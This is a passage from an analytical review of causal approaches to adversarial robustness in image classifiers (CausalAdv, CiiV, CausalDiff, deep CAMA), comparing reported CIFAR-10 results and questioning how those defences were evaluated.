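A second version, CausalAdv-T, builds on TRADES. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divided a classifier's errors under attack into two parts. One is the share of natural images it misclassifies, and the other is the share it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, where an attacker can push them across. TRADES has one term for each:

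min E[ L(f(x), y) + w · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here L is a loss such as the cross-entropy, and x′ ranges over the allowed perturbed versions of x. The first term penalizes incorrect predictions on the natural image. The second penalizes changes in the prediction under perturbation, whether or not the prediction is correct, which pushes the decision boundary away from the images. Ordinary adversarial training instead compares the prediction on the perturbed image with the correct label.

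The weight w controls the trade-off between robust accuracy and accuracy on natural images. When Zhang, Xing and colleagues raised w from 1 to 5 on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, robust accuracy rose from 44.68% to 50.64%, and natural accuracy fell from 87.01% to 81.72%.

The CausalAdv objective becomes TRADES if λ is zero and the label in the first term is replaced with the network's prediction on the natural image. The parameter γ then corresponds to 1/w. The match is exact if TRADES uses the cross-entropy, but *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes the second term with a KL divergence, which differs from the cross-entropy by the entropy of one of the two predictions.

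Without the style term, the causal derivation gives two existing methods, neither of which requires a graph. This is reassuring about the derivation, but it means that anything the graph contributes to training must come from the terms multiplied by λ.

### How CausalAdv estimates style

The last layer of a classifier turns a list of activations r(x) into class scores by multiplying it by a weight matrix W_c. CausalAdv treats these scores as the estimated content. For style it takes a second linear function of the same activations and adds Gaussian noise:

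content: ĉ = W_c · r
style: ŝ = W_s · r + σ · n

Zhang and colleagues choose W_s to be orthogonal to W_c after accounting for the covariance of the activations, which makes ĉ and ŝ uncorrelated. If the activations also follow a normal distribution, ĉ and ŝ are independent, as the graph requires of content and style.

They avoid sampling the noise by using an upper bound on its average effect. For a linear g with weight vector W_j for class j, the bound adds (σ²/2) · ‖W_j − W_y‖² to the score of each wrong class j, where y is the correct class. The second classifier must then score the correct class above the others by a wider margin, and large differences between the weight vectors increase the loss. This penalty is a form of regularization, and it would have the same effect on a classifier unrelated to style.

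The procedure defines "style" as whatever part of the activations the last layer does not use for its scores, without reference to texture, lighting or background. In a ResNet-18 with ten classes, W_c covers at most ten of the 512 directions, so the estimated style includes at least 502 of them. A pasture would count as content if the last layer used it, and a detail along the edge of a hoof would count as style if the last layer did not use it.

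The assumptions are also in tension. If the estimated style ŝ were independent of the class scores, and the scores determined the correct label, then ŝ would contain no information about the label and g could only guess. With ten equally common classes, its cross-entropy could not fall below log 10, about 2.30, however long it trained. The style term can therefore improve the network only to the extent that the independence fails or the class scores do not fully determine the label. Dropping independence from the graph would let style predict the label, but it would also remove the reason for choosing W_s orthogonal to W_c.

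The style term is also odd for a method that attributes adversarial examples to the association between style and label. It rewards the network for predicting the label from ŝ on both natural and perturbed images, which makes that prediction more reliable under attack but does not weaken the association. In effect, CausalAdv adversarially trains a second classifier on the directions that the first one leaves unused. In the language of Ilyas and colleagues, this should encourage the shared part of the network to compute more robust features, whatever their causes.

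### Results on CIFAR-10

The main experiments use a ResNet-18 at the 8/255 budget. Zhang and colleagues report results for the best and last checkpoints of each network. They use 20-step PGD and the C&W attack, which targets the gap between the correct class's score and the highest wrong score.

| Method | Ordinary accuracy, best | PGD, best | C&W, best | Ordinary accuracy, last | PGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
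| Adversarial training | 83.56% | 51.92% | 51.00% | 84.65% | 46.38% |
| CausalAdv-M | 80.42% | 54.44% | 52.51% | 83.72% | 51.82% |
| TRADES | 81.39% | 53.64% | 51.39% | 82.91% | 52.80% |
| CausalAdv-T | 81.22% | 54.55% | 52.95% | 81.62% | 53.64% |

At the best checkpoint, CausalAdv-M gains 2.5 points under PGD over ordinary adversarial training but loses 3.1 points of ordinary accuracy. Switching from adversarial training to TRADES, or raising the weight w in TRADES, can produce a similar trade-off without any style term. The comparison with TRADES is more informative, because CausalAdv-T gains 0.9 points under PGD and 1.6 under C&W with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. With a smaller λ of 0.2, it does slightly better than TRADES on all three measures.

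On the harder CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the PGD gains are 2.5 points over adversarial training and 0.7 over TRADES.

Accuracy under PGD can overstate a model's robustness, and this may have happened with CausalAdv. When Zhang and colleagues attacked the last checkpoint of CausalAdv-M with 100 steps instead of 20, its accuracy fell from 51.82% to 48.05%. The original TRADES model, a larger network, lost only 0.18 points when Zhang, Xing and colleagues went from 20 steps to 1,000. The two tests differ in several settings, but the drop for CausalAdv-M is large enough to warrant some caution about CausalAdv's 20-step figures. However, an adaptive attack that included CausalAdv's own loss lowered the 20-step figure by only 0.14 points.

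AutoAttack gives the most reliable comparison. On WRN-34-10, a wider and deeper network, the results are:

| Method | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | Gain from the style term |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 49.58% | – |
| CausalAdv-M | 51.56% | 1.98 points |
| TRADES | 52.46% | – |
| CausalAdv-T | 54.09% | 1.63 points |

The gain survives, so it is not just an artefact of weak attacks.

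CausalAdv also reduces robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls on test images late in training while it keeps rising on the training images. With a ResNet-18, ordinary adversarial training loses 5.5 points between the best and last checkpoints under PGD, and CausalAdv-M loses 2.6. (The paper's text gives 50.93% for the last checkpoint, but in its table that is the C&W figure.) TRADES loses only 0.8 points on this network, about the same as CausalAdv-T. On WRN-34-10, however, TRADES loses 4.7 points and CausalAdv-T loses 2.2, while CausalAdv-M improves on adversarial training by only one point.

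This may be the most useful practical result in the paper. But the graph has no variable for the length of training, and nothing in it explains why reliance on style should grow late in training. A penalty that keeps a network from fitting its training images too closely should help in just this way.

### Would any extra loss have done as well?

The ablation study in the paper's appendix was the natural place to answer this, but it mostly regroups the main results by the objective terms each method uses. Its CIFAR-100 columns repeat the CIFAR-10 figures, evidently by mistake.

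Under PGD on ResNet-18, adding the style term to adversarial training gains 2.5 points, and switching to TRADES gains 1.7. Doing both gains 2.6, hardly more than the style term alone. If the style term removed a source of vulnerability that TRADES overlooks, the combined gain should be closer to the sum of the two. Under AutoAttack on WRN-34-10, the separate gains are 2.0 and 2.9 points, and the combined gain is 4.5, close to their sum. The overlap on the smaller network may therefore reflect its limited capacity or the weaker attack.

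The size of the gain also depends on λ. Zhang and colleagues tried five values between 0.2 and 2.0 and describe the method as relatively insensitive to the choice. CausalAdv-M beats adversarial training under PGD at every value, by between 1.2 and 2.5 points. CausalAdv-T at λ = 2.0 has an ordinary accuracy of 74.42% and does worse than TRADES on every measure. The CIFAR-10 results in the main table use the λ with the highest PGD accuracy in each case, which probably overstates the gain a little. These results also use a neural network for g, although the bound on the noise assumes a linear g. With a linear g, the gain of CausalAdv-M under C&W falls from 1.5 points to 0.4.

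Methods without a causal motivation produce similar gains. On RobustBench, the original TRADES model scores 53.08% on WRN-34-10. Adversarial weight perturbation, which trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights change, reaches 56.17% on the same architecture. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) reports a gain of 1 to 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 over a strong version of that method, and its WRN-34-10 model scores 57.81% on RobustBench. CausalAdv is not on the leaderboard, so there is no independent score to compare with its 54.09%.

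Scores for the same method can differ between laboratories by more than the gain. For ordinary adversarial training, the AutoAttack score is 44.04% on RobustBench, 46.26% in the reproduction by *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024), and 49.58% in the CausalAdv paper. To their credit, Zhang and colleagues compared their method with an unusually strong baseline. Because scores vary between laboratories, only comparisons within one set of experiments are worth much, and the tables in the CausalAdv paper give the spread over repeated runs for CausalAdv but not for the baselines.

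Later methods that add causal techniques to adversarial training have also improved robustness. *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network* (2023) adds a term based on instrumental variables to MART, a variant of adversarial training that emphasises misclassified images. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, accuracy rose by 2.5 points under PGD but only from 42.0% to 42.7% under AutoAttack. *Mitigating Adversarial Vulnerability through Causal Parameter Estimation by Adversarial Double Machine Learning* (2023) adapts a technique that economists use to estimate causal effects. For one vision transformer, it improved on TRADES by more than seven points against every attack on two datasets, but by only about two to three points on a third. Because these methods rest on different causal assumptions, their gains cannot all be evidence for the same graph.

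By the rule set out at the start, the improvement from CausalAdv does not favour the causal explanation, because both explanations give a reason to expect it. Zhang and colleagues expected it on the basis of their causal graph. The correlation-based explanation also gives a reason to expect it, since the extra classifier trains more of the network on perturbed images and so penalises fragile features wherever they come from.

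Some fairly easy controls could separate the two readings. One would give g all 512 activations instead of the part orthogonal to W_c, and another would give it a random selection of directions. Both substitutes should do worse if the orthogonal part matters because it isolates style, but about as well if any second classifier helps. A third control would apply the margin penalty to the main classifier and leave out g. TRADES would also need the same amount of tuning as CausalAdv-T.

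None of these would show whether the network had stopped relying on style in the ordinary sense, because that requires a definition of style from outside the network. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* comes closer. It uses masks to separate objects from backgrounds, and compares a classifier's confidence in the correct label on the whole image with its confidence on the background alone. Its predecessor always subtracted the background's influence from the class scores, which discarded useful information. The newer method estimates for each image whether the background helps or misleads.

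The same kind of measurement would work for CausalAdv. Someone could paste the objects from test images onto random backgrounds and compare CausalAdv-T with TRADES, without any attack. The causal explanation predicts that the network with the higher robust accuracy will also lose less accuracy when the backgrounds change. The correlation-based explanation does not predict this, and a result showing that adversarial training can make linear models rely more on spurious features suggests that the opposite is possible.

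## Defences that try to remove confounding

CausalAdv still trains on attacked images. Tang, Tao and Zhang (2021) tried to make a network ignore confounders without showing it any attacks. Their paper, *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention*, begins with an objection to the correlation-based explanation.

### The charge of circular reasoning

Tang and colleagues say that explaining attacks by features identified through attacks is "circular reasoning." They want to explain fragile features without mentioning attacks.

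The definition of a useful non-robust feature is not circular, because such a feature must be fragile and also predict the label on unperturbed images. Training on relabelled images tests the second requirement. Ordinary PGD examples pass this test and Nakkiran's fail it, so the claim that a perturbation contains useful non-robust features is not true by definition.

The objection does identify a gap, because the definitions don't explain where fragile features come from or why people ignore them. Tang and colleagues propose that these features are confounding effects. Their example is a network that recognises the digit 1 by counting vertical edges. Adding faint edges is much easier for an attacker than redrawing the digit. But the example fits the proposal poorly, because the vertical edges of a 1 come from its own stroke. Counting them is a crude way of measuring content, and we don't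 need a confounder to explain why it works.

### Attacks that were not in the training

Tang and colleagues describe adversarial training as "passive immunization", which protects a network against the attacks it was trained on. If the proposal is right, a network that has learned only causal features should also resist attacks it was never trained on. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) makes the broader prediction that causal methods will protect medical classifiers against both attacks and changes in the data source.

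An unfamiliar attack may search the same set of perturbations in a new way, or it may make a new kind of change, such as moving pixels instead of recolouring them. Under the correlation-based definitions, a feature that is robust to one set of perturbations is robust to every attack within that set, but it may be fragile under a different set. Adversarial training should therefore often fail against new kinds of change. The definitions do not determine whether another training method would do better.

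The causal prediction is stronger because it covers every change that leaves the content unchanged. It also assumes that causal features are robust, since otherwise learning only those features would not be enough. Feature b in the four-feature example is causal but fragile.

### How an instrumental variable works

Tang and colleagues try to remove confounding with an instrumental variable, a tool economists use when they cannot observe the confounder. Kim, Lee and Ro (2023) explain it with the effect of education on earnings. Ability and family background influence both, so comparing people with more and less education would not isolate the effect of education. The economist David Card used distance to a college as an instrument. Living near a college makes further study more likely but presumably has no other connection with earnings, so any difference in earnings between people who live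 near a college and those who live farther away should come from education.

A valid instrument must be independent of the confounder, and it must affect the outcome only through the variable under study. Tang and colleagues show how this helps in a linear model, where c is the confounder, r the instrument and b an independent remainder:

x = w_cx · c + w_rx · r + b
y = w_xy · x + w_cy · c

The aim is to find w_xy, the effect of x on y. Suppose w_xy is 2, w_cy is 3 and the other two weights are 1, and c and b both have variance 1. With r fixed, a regression of y on x gives a slope of 3.5 rather than 2, because x is correlated with c, which also affects y.

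When c = 1 and b = 0, changing r from 0 to 1 raises x from 1 to 2 and y from 5 to 7. The confounder contributes 3 to y both times, so it cancels in the difference, and dividing 7 − 5 by 2 − 1 gives the correct effect, 2.

### Masks modelled on the retina

The method, CiiV (causal intervention by instrumental variable), uses a mask as the instrument. The design imitates the human retina, which has far more receptors near its centre than at its edges. During training, CiiV does the following:

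1. It picks a centre from a grid of nine points on the image and keeps pixels at random, with a probability that falls with distance from the centre.
2. It changes the brightness by random amounts, sets negative values to zero and averages three such versions.
3. It trains the network to classify the masked images correctly.
4. For each pair of masks i and j, it adds a penalty of ‖α_j · F(x_i) − α_i · F(x_j)‖, where F(x_i) is the network's activations on the image under mask i and α_i is the share of pixels that this mask keeps.

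The penalty is based on the assumption that the network's response to causal features grows in proportion to α_i, the visible share of the image, while the confounder contributes a fixed amount u. Then F(x_i) = α_i · D + u, where D is the response to the causal features of the whole image. The terms with D cancel in the penalty, leaving (α_j − α_i) · u, so the network can lower the penalty by making u smaller. If two masks keep the same share of the image, as any two corner masks do on average, the remaining term in this derivation is zero.

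To illustrate the idea, Tang and colleagues made a dataset of triangles, squares and circles with small coloured blocks scattered over the pictures. Each block in a triangle picture has an 80% chance of being blue, a 10% chance of being green and a 10% chance of being red. The favoured colour is green in pictures of squares and red in pictures of circles. Attacks on an ordinary network mostly recoloured the blocks and barely changed the shapes, whereas attacks on a network trained with CiiV altered the shapes.

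This is fairly good evidence that CiiV can shift a network from colour to shape, at least when the researchers built in the confounder and so know what it is. But the attack had a budget of 128/255, sixteen times the usual one, which is enough to turn a whole square red. The usual 8/255 is too small to turn a blue block green. The blocks are therefore robust style features, like the pasture behind a cow, and the pictures do not show that confounding causes vulnerability to small perturbations.

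### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

The main experiments use a ResNet-18 and AutoAttack, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Randomised smoothing, one of the comparisons, adds random noise to several copies of the image and combines the classifier's predictions on them.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, unperturbed | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | CIFAR-100, unperturbed | CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
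| Ordinary training | 94.42% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 74.53% | 0.0% |
| Randomised smoothing | 83.44% | 40.10% | 75.02% | 54.63% | 18.50% |
| Adversarial training | 83.94% | 43.18% | 55.46% | 56.48% | 20.04% |
| CiiV | 86.89% | 43.23% | 82.48% | 58.88% | 23.05% |
| CiiV with adversarial training | 81.35% | 54.21% | 78.97% | 51.73% | 32.01% |

Taken at face value, these results are what the causal explanation predicts. CiiV matched adversarial training under the ℓ∞ attack without training on any attacks, and beat it by 27 points under the ℓ2 attack, which neither network was trained on. Whether this supports the causal explanation, though, depends on whether the masks really act as an instrument, whether the same training would work without the causal argument, and whether the robustness is real.

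### Is the mask a valid instrument?

The linear example does not match the CiiV graph, whether Y is the network's prediction or the true label. In the graph, Y is the prediction. The network's only input is the image, so a confounder can affect the prediction only through the image, and the linear model's separate path from c to y does not exist for a network. If Y were the true label, that path could exist, but masking a photograph of a cat does not change its label, so the difference in y would always be zero.

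The mask also hides parts of the confounding pattern along with parts of the object, whereas the instrument in the linear example did not affect c. Tang and colleagues therefore need the mask to affect the prediction only through causal features. To meet this condition, they assume that causal features are global structures, which change steadily from mask to mask, and that confounders are small local patterns, which a mask either hides or leaves visible. This assumption conflicts with the derivation of the penalty, where the confounder contributes the same amount under every mask. The penalty may still discourage erratic responses, but the theory of instrumental variables no longer explains why it would do so.

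The assumption about size and place is doubtful. A pasture that fills the picture evenly contributes green pixels in proportion to how much of the picture is visible, so it would pass as causal. A camera's faint noise pattern would also pass, on average, although it is a fragile style feature. Fine detail along the edge of a hoof is content, but it would look like a confounder because it is local. The penalty sorts features by how widely they spread over the image, which is not how either explanation sorts them.

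In an appendix, Tang and colleagues restrict their confounders to "fragile" patterns. A keyboard often appears with a monitor and is a confounder in the ordinary sense, but they exclude such cases because an attacker is not allowed to add or erase a keyboard. The restriction is sensible and openly stated, but it defines confounders partly by their fragility. Confounders were supposed to explain fragility, so the charge of circularity now applies to Tang and colleagues' own account.

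### Masks, penalty and noise

The ablations partly show whether augmentation and a consistency penalty would do as well without the causal argument. On CIFAR-100, training with the masks but without the penalty gives 18.32% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack, about four fifths of CiiV's 23.05%. Random centres work nearly as well as the fixed grid, at 22.90%. The penalty, which is derived from the causal argument, adds 4.7 points under attack but lowers accuracy on unperturbed images by 3 points.

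On CIFAR-10, Tang and colleagues also tested a defence that penalises inconsistent activations across versions of an image with different numerical precision. It scored 2.92%. Randomised smoothing, which adds noise but has no such penalty, scored 40.10%, close to CiiV's 43.23%. Noise therefore seems to matter much more than consistency. They did not include a control with a plain consistency penalty on noisy copies of the image, without the coverage weights α. If that control matched CiiV, the causal derivation would have added nothing to the training.

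The number of noisy versions that CiiV averages also has a large effect:

| Versions averaged | Unperturbed | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.44% | 57.25% |
| 2 | 85.84% | 48.36% |
| 3 (default) | 86.89% | 43.23% |
| 4 | 87.71% | 40.14% |
| 5 | 88.29% | 37.87% |

Tang and colleagues argue that less averaging suppresses more of the confounding patterns. Another possible explanation is that less averaging leaves more randomness, which interferes with the attack. The attack computes a gradient for one random draw of mask and brightness, and the network then classifies the image using another draw. With a single version of the image, an ordinary ResNet-18 trained without adversarial examples scores higher than the 56.17% that adversarial weight perturbation achieves on a much larger network, which is a reason to be suspicious of the result.

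The standard remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), in which the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Tang and colleagues report many checks, but EOT is not among them. One of the checks they do report points to a problem. After ten steps of PGD on CIFAR-10, CiiV leads adversarial training by 50.75% to 47.19%, but when they ran PGD until the results stopped changing, the adversarially trained networks were ahead. They also tried attacks that need no gradients, at twice the usual budget. These attacks are too weak to show whether CiiV is robust, because an undefended network still got 68.60% of its answers right under one of the more elaborate ones.

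No one appears to have published an independent test of CiiV with EOT. Testing a defence only with standard attacks can greatly overestimate its robustness. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), which tests a different defence, AutoAttack succeeded on at most 52% of CIFAR-100 images, while an attack designed for the defence succeeded on more than 85%. The paper adds that arguments from human vision can suggest a defence but don't reliably show that it works, which applies to CiiV because the main argument for its masks is based on the retina.

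### The attack as its own instrument

In *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network*, Kim, Lee and Ro are more cautious and treat the confounder as unknown. They list non-robust features as one candidate, alongside excessive linearity, statistical fluctuations and the frequency content of images. On this view, the correlation-based explanation is one hypothesis about what the confounder might be.

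Their instrument Z is the change that an attack causes in the activations of an adversarially trained network:

Z = F(x + δ) − F(x)

Kim and colleagues train a small network, h, to turn activations from attacked images into features that lead to the correct label. They train h against a second network, which searches for altered activations on which h does badly. They call the output of h the causal features. They then train a new classifier with an added loss term that pulls its predictions on attacked images towards the predictions from these features.

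They check whether Z is a valid instrument, whereas Tang and colleagues assume that theirs is. To show that Z has no direct influence on the answer, they feed Z alone through the remaining layers of the network and find an accuracy of 0.0%. But random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10%, so a prediction that is never correct shows that Z carries information about the label. This is to be expected, because the attacker uses the correct label to choose δ. The attack also depends on the image, so Z is unlikely to be independent of any confounders the image contains.

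The gains in accuracy are small but consistent. Kim and colleagues added their causal term to five kinds of adversarial training, on three network designs and three datasets, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose in all 45 comparisons. On CIFAR-10 it rose by 2.0 to 3.9 points over plain adversarial training, but only by 0.6 to 1.3 points over the four stronger methods, including TRADES. This suggests that the causal term has partly the same effect as regularisers with no causal motivation. The experiments also provide little evidence about unfamiliar attacks, since every network was trained on adversarial examples.

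Later work has continued in both directions. *Exploring Causal Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Defense* again uses instrumental variables, to counter what it calls spurious correlations between non-robust features and the prediction. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* addresses visible backgrounds instead. Its method, HICAT, perturbs each image to raise the network's confidence, subtracts part of the background's contribution from the resulting class scores, and uses the corrected scores as a target for adversarial training. HICAT reaches 54.56% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, compared with 53.10% for its predecessor.

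HICAT counts a background as helpful or neutral if a classifier is more confident with the object in the picture than without it. But the classifier will be more confident whenever the object itself helps, even if the background is misleading. HICAT's improvement may be real, but this comparison cannot show that it comes from distinguishing misleading backgrounds from helpful or neutral ones.

### CausalDiff

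*CausalDiff* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) makes the most ambitious claim about unfamiliar attacks. Its defence uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images and so can generate new ones. The defence describes each image with two codes, one for content and one for style. As in the CausalAdv graph, style alone cannot predict the label, so there is no confounding in the usual sense to remove. The researchers hope the style code will absorb the attacker's perturbation.

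With C for content and S for style, training maximises

I(X; C, S) + I(Y; C) − I(C; S) − λ · I(X; C, S)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The codes should together describe the image X, content should predict the label Y, and the two codes should share as little as possible. The last term limits how much detail they keep.

At test time, the diffusion model first purifies the image by making it slightly more typical of the training data. The method then searches for the two codes that best reconstruct the purified image, and a classifier predicts the label from the content code alone.

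Zhang, Chen and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data with known content and style. An ordinary classifier fell to 0% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 1.2. Two models of how the data arise did much better, even at a budget of 6.4. The one with a single code for content and style had 61.4% accuracy, and the one with separate codes had 71.8%. Most of the improvement therefore came from modelling how the data arise, and separating content from style added 10.4 percentage points.

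The CIFAR-10 evaluation used AutoAttack and StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values. The adversarially trained networks in the table also learned from generated images. The robust diffusion classifier is an earlier defence that combines purification with a diffusion model of each class and does not separate content from style.

| Defence | Unperturbed | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ | AutoAttack, ℓ2 | StAdv |
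|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 2.93% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 95.90% | 53.32% | 84.77% | 5.08% |
| Robust diffusion classifier | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 89.45% |
| CausalDiff | 90.23% | 83.01% | 86.33% | 89.84% |
| CausalDiff without the two codes | 83.20% | 74.61% | 75.59% | 82.23% |
| CausalDiff without purification | 91.21% | 69.14% | 84.96% | 91.21% |

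The accuracy of adversarially trained models collapses under StAdv, which is consistent with both explanations. CausalDiff and the robust diffusion classifier both avoid this collapse, so resistance to this unfamiliar attack does not depend on isolating the causes of the label. CausalDiff's codes add about eight points of accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack, but without purification they do slightly worse there than adversarial training.

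The StAdv results for CausalDiff look too good. The paper describes a test sample of 512 images, and the percentages fit that number. If so, CausalDiff classified only two fewer images correctly under attack, and the version without purification classified just as many correctly as before. Because the same attack sharply reduces the accuracy of adversarially trained networks, it may have failed here because it could not search effectively through a long and partly random computation. The same comparison also reports accuracies of 8.76% and 24.36% under the ℓ∞ attack for the two versions of CausalAdv, whose own paper reports 54.09% and 51.56%. Differences between laboratories are rarely that large, so one of the two papers probably tested a faulty model or used a faulty procedure.

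### Re-evaluations of diffusion defences

No outside group seems to have re-tested CausalDiff, but several have re-tested similar purifiers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues report 88.48% accuracy for CausalDiff and 81.40% for DiffPure, one of those purifiers, under an attack that combines EOT with approximate gradients. *ADBM* (2024) attacked DiffPure with exact gradients and many random draws, and found an accuracy of only 41% to 46% in its full-length version. If the approximate attack overstated DiffPure's accuracy by about 35 points, CausalDiff's 88.48% is weak evidence of robustness. The AutoAttack figures are more trustworthy, because Zhang, Chen and colleagues computed gradients through the whole pipeline for white-box attacks.

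*AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of diffusion models, and it describes PGD with EOT as the more effective test. The choice of test can reverse a ranking, as in *NADD* (2026), whose purifier beats adversarial training on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack but loses to it under PGD with EOT.

Much of the apparent robustness comes from randomness. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) let the attacker and the defence use the same random draws, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped to 23.7%. Because this is well above zero, the paper concludes that purification gives some real protection. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) goes further and concludes that these models evade attacks through randomness and cannot remove the perturbation.

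Diffusion defences do not resist every new kind of attack either. In *TARO* (2026), two standard purifiers scored 0.0% on CIFAR-10 against DiffBreak, a 2025 attack that makes smooth, coarse changes which a denoiser tends to leave in place. These changes can exceed the usual pixel budget, so the result does not contradict the earlier scores, but it does show that success against StAdv did not predict success against DiffBreak. CausalDiff's purification step may share this weakness, and it is unknown whether its content code would compensate.

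One of CausalDiff's tests involves no attacker and comes closer to an intervention on style. Zhang, Chen and colleagues added fog to photographs of German traffic signs, which changes the picture's appearance but not the sign. CausalDiff's accuracy fell by 11.7 points, from 97.85% to 86.13%, while three adversarially trained networks lost between 14 and 20 points. The causal explanation predicts a difference in this direction, and with no attacker to mislead, randomness in CausalDiff's computation cannot have produced it that way. But the comparison included no diffusion classifier without separate codes, so the advantage may come from the diffusion model alone.

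## Augmentation that changes style while keeping content

The fog in CausalDiff appeared only in the test pictures, but researchers can alter training pictures similarly by recolouring them, shifting them or repainting their surfaces while keeping the labels. This is ordinary data augmentation, and in causal terms it is an intervention on style.

If networks are vulnerable because they rely on style, training with this augmentation should also make them harder to fool with small perturbations. The correlation-based explanation predicts a gain only if the augmentation reduces the usefulness of features that small perturbations can flip, whether those features come from content or style.

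The four-feature example shows how different the two can be. Breaking the link between style and label raised accuracy under attack from 11% to 14%. Now suppose we train a classifier on only the content features a and b, and add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every training measurement. The noise raises b's variance from 0.01 to 0.26, but a's only from 1 to 1.25. The best weight on a falls from 2 to 1.6, and the best weight on b falls from 20 to about 0.77. Accuracy under attack rises from 14% to 91%, although the noise has nothing to do with style.

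Texture counts as style, but much of it is fine detail that a small perturbation can alter, so changing it may also remove fragile features. Both explanations could therefore account for a gain in robustness from training on varied textures, but only the causal one would have trouble if there were no gain.

### A causal model of manipulated images

Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020), in *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, built a classifier, deep CAMA (causal manipulation augmented model), around a graph in which the image X has three causes: the label Y, manipulations M that somebody could carry out from outside, and all remaining causes Z. For handwritten digits, M includes shifts and rotations, and Z includes the writer's handwriting. Both M and Z are style in the sense used so far. A valid manipulation intervenes on M and leaves Y and Z unchanged, since changing Y would change the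 correct answer.

The graph gives the model its form:

p(x, y, z, m) = p(y) · p(z) · p(m) · p(x | y, z, m)

Deep CAMA is a generative classifier. It learns how images arise from their causes, and it classifies an image by finding the label under which that image is most probable. The technique is that of a variational autoencoder, in which one network infers hidden causes from an image and another reconstructs the image from them. The method has several parts:

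1. **Training on clean images.** The researchers set m to 0, meaning "no manipulation", and maximise a lower bound on log p(x, y | do(m = 0)). The bound is the average of log [ p(x | y, z, m = 0) · p(y) · p(z) / q(z | x, y, m = 0) ], where q is the inference network's estimate of z and the average runs over values of z drawn from q.
2. **Training on manipulated images, if there are any.** The model infers m from each manipulated image. It needs to know which images are clean, but not what happened to the others.
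3. **Prediction.** The model draws a value of m from the image and several values of z for each candidate label, then compares how well the labels account for the image.
4. **Fine-tuning at test time.** The researchers take unlabelled test images and adjust the parts of the network that handle M until those images become more probable. The parts that handle Y and Z stay fixed, because a manipulation does not change how a digit's identity or the writer's hand affects the picture.

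The fourth step is the most distinctive because an ordinary network has no separate part for manipulations, so its designer has no comparable reason to adjust only some of the weights.

### Shifted digits

Zhang, Zhang and Li trained a fully connected network on centred MNIST digits, and it lost accuracy as the test digits moved away from the centre. Adding vertically shifted digits to the training set improved accuracy on vertical shifts but made accuracy on horizontal shifts worse than with no augmentation. Training on horizontal shifts likewise hurt accuracy on vertical ones. A wider network did no better. In a convolutional network, whose design already gives it some tolerance to movement, training on vertical shifts still hurt accuracy on horizontal ones, but training on horizontal shifts had little effect on accuracy on vertical ones.

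Varying one aspect of style did not help with another and sometimes hurt, which casts doubt on the idea that varying style makes a network ignore style in general.

Before fine-tuning, Deep CAMA trained on clean digits was only slightly better than the ordinary network. Fine-tuning on test images with the same kind of shift clearly improved it, and in one experiment 1% of the shifted test images was enough. Fine-tuning on the other kind of shift did no harm. The paper describes the result of fine-tuning on horizontal shifts and testing on vertical ones as generalisation to an unseen manipulation, but when the test shifts were horizontal, the curves with and without fine-tuning on vertical shifts overlap. Adding shifted digits to the training set also helped with that kind of shift, without the side effect seen in the ordinary network.

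The comparison somewhat favours deep CAMA, because the fine-tuned model has seen unlabelled shifted test images and the ordinary network has not. One reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, suspected that an ordinary network trained on both kinds of shift would handle both. The results also don't cover small perturbations, because moving a digit by a few pixels turns black pixels white along every stroke, far beyond any usual ℓ∞ budget.

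### Deep CAMA under attack

The paper also tests small perturbations, using PGD and the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step in the direction that raises the loss. On MNIST, deep CAMA was much more robust than the ordinary network, and fine-tuning added another 20 to 40 percentage points. On a CIFAR-10 task of telling aeroplanes from frogs, deep CAMA classified 88.85% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.60% for a convolutional network, but it was more robust to both attacks. Fine-tuning added 5 to 8 points in most cases but failed against PGD at the largest allowed perturbation, 0.2 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

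Simpler explanations could account for this result, though on its own it seems to support the causal prediction. The aeroplane-and-frog model trained on images with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255 budget, and the paper mentions no such noise for the convolutional network. Judging by the four-feature arithmetic, noise alone can make a large difference. The gain from fine-tuning may also arise partly because the researchers scored the same adversarial examples before and after the weights changed. An attacker who expected the fine-tuning could plan for it. Prediction also depends on random draws of m and z, which can hamper a gradient attack, as happened with the diffusion defences.

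More basically, deep CAMA was robust to these attacks, but its causal graph does not predict that. A gradient attack depends on the correct label, Y, and on the network's weights, whereas M in deep CAMA's graph depends on neither. (The CausalAdv graph includes both dependencies.) Zhang, Zhang and Li say that their design excludes such attacks, which may not count as valid manipulations because they depend on Y.

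### Is the causal part decorative?

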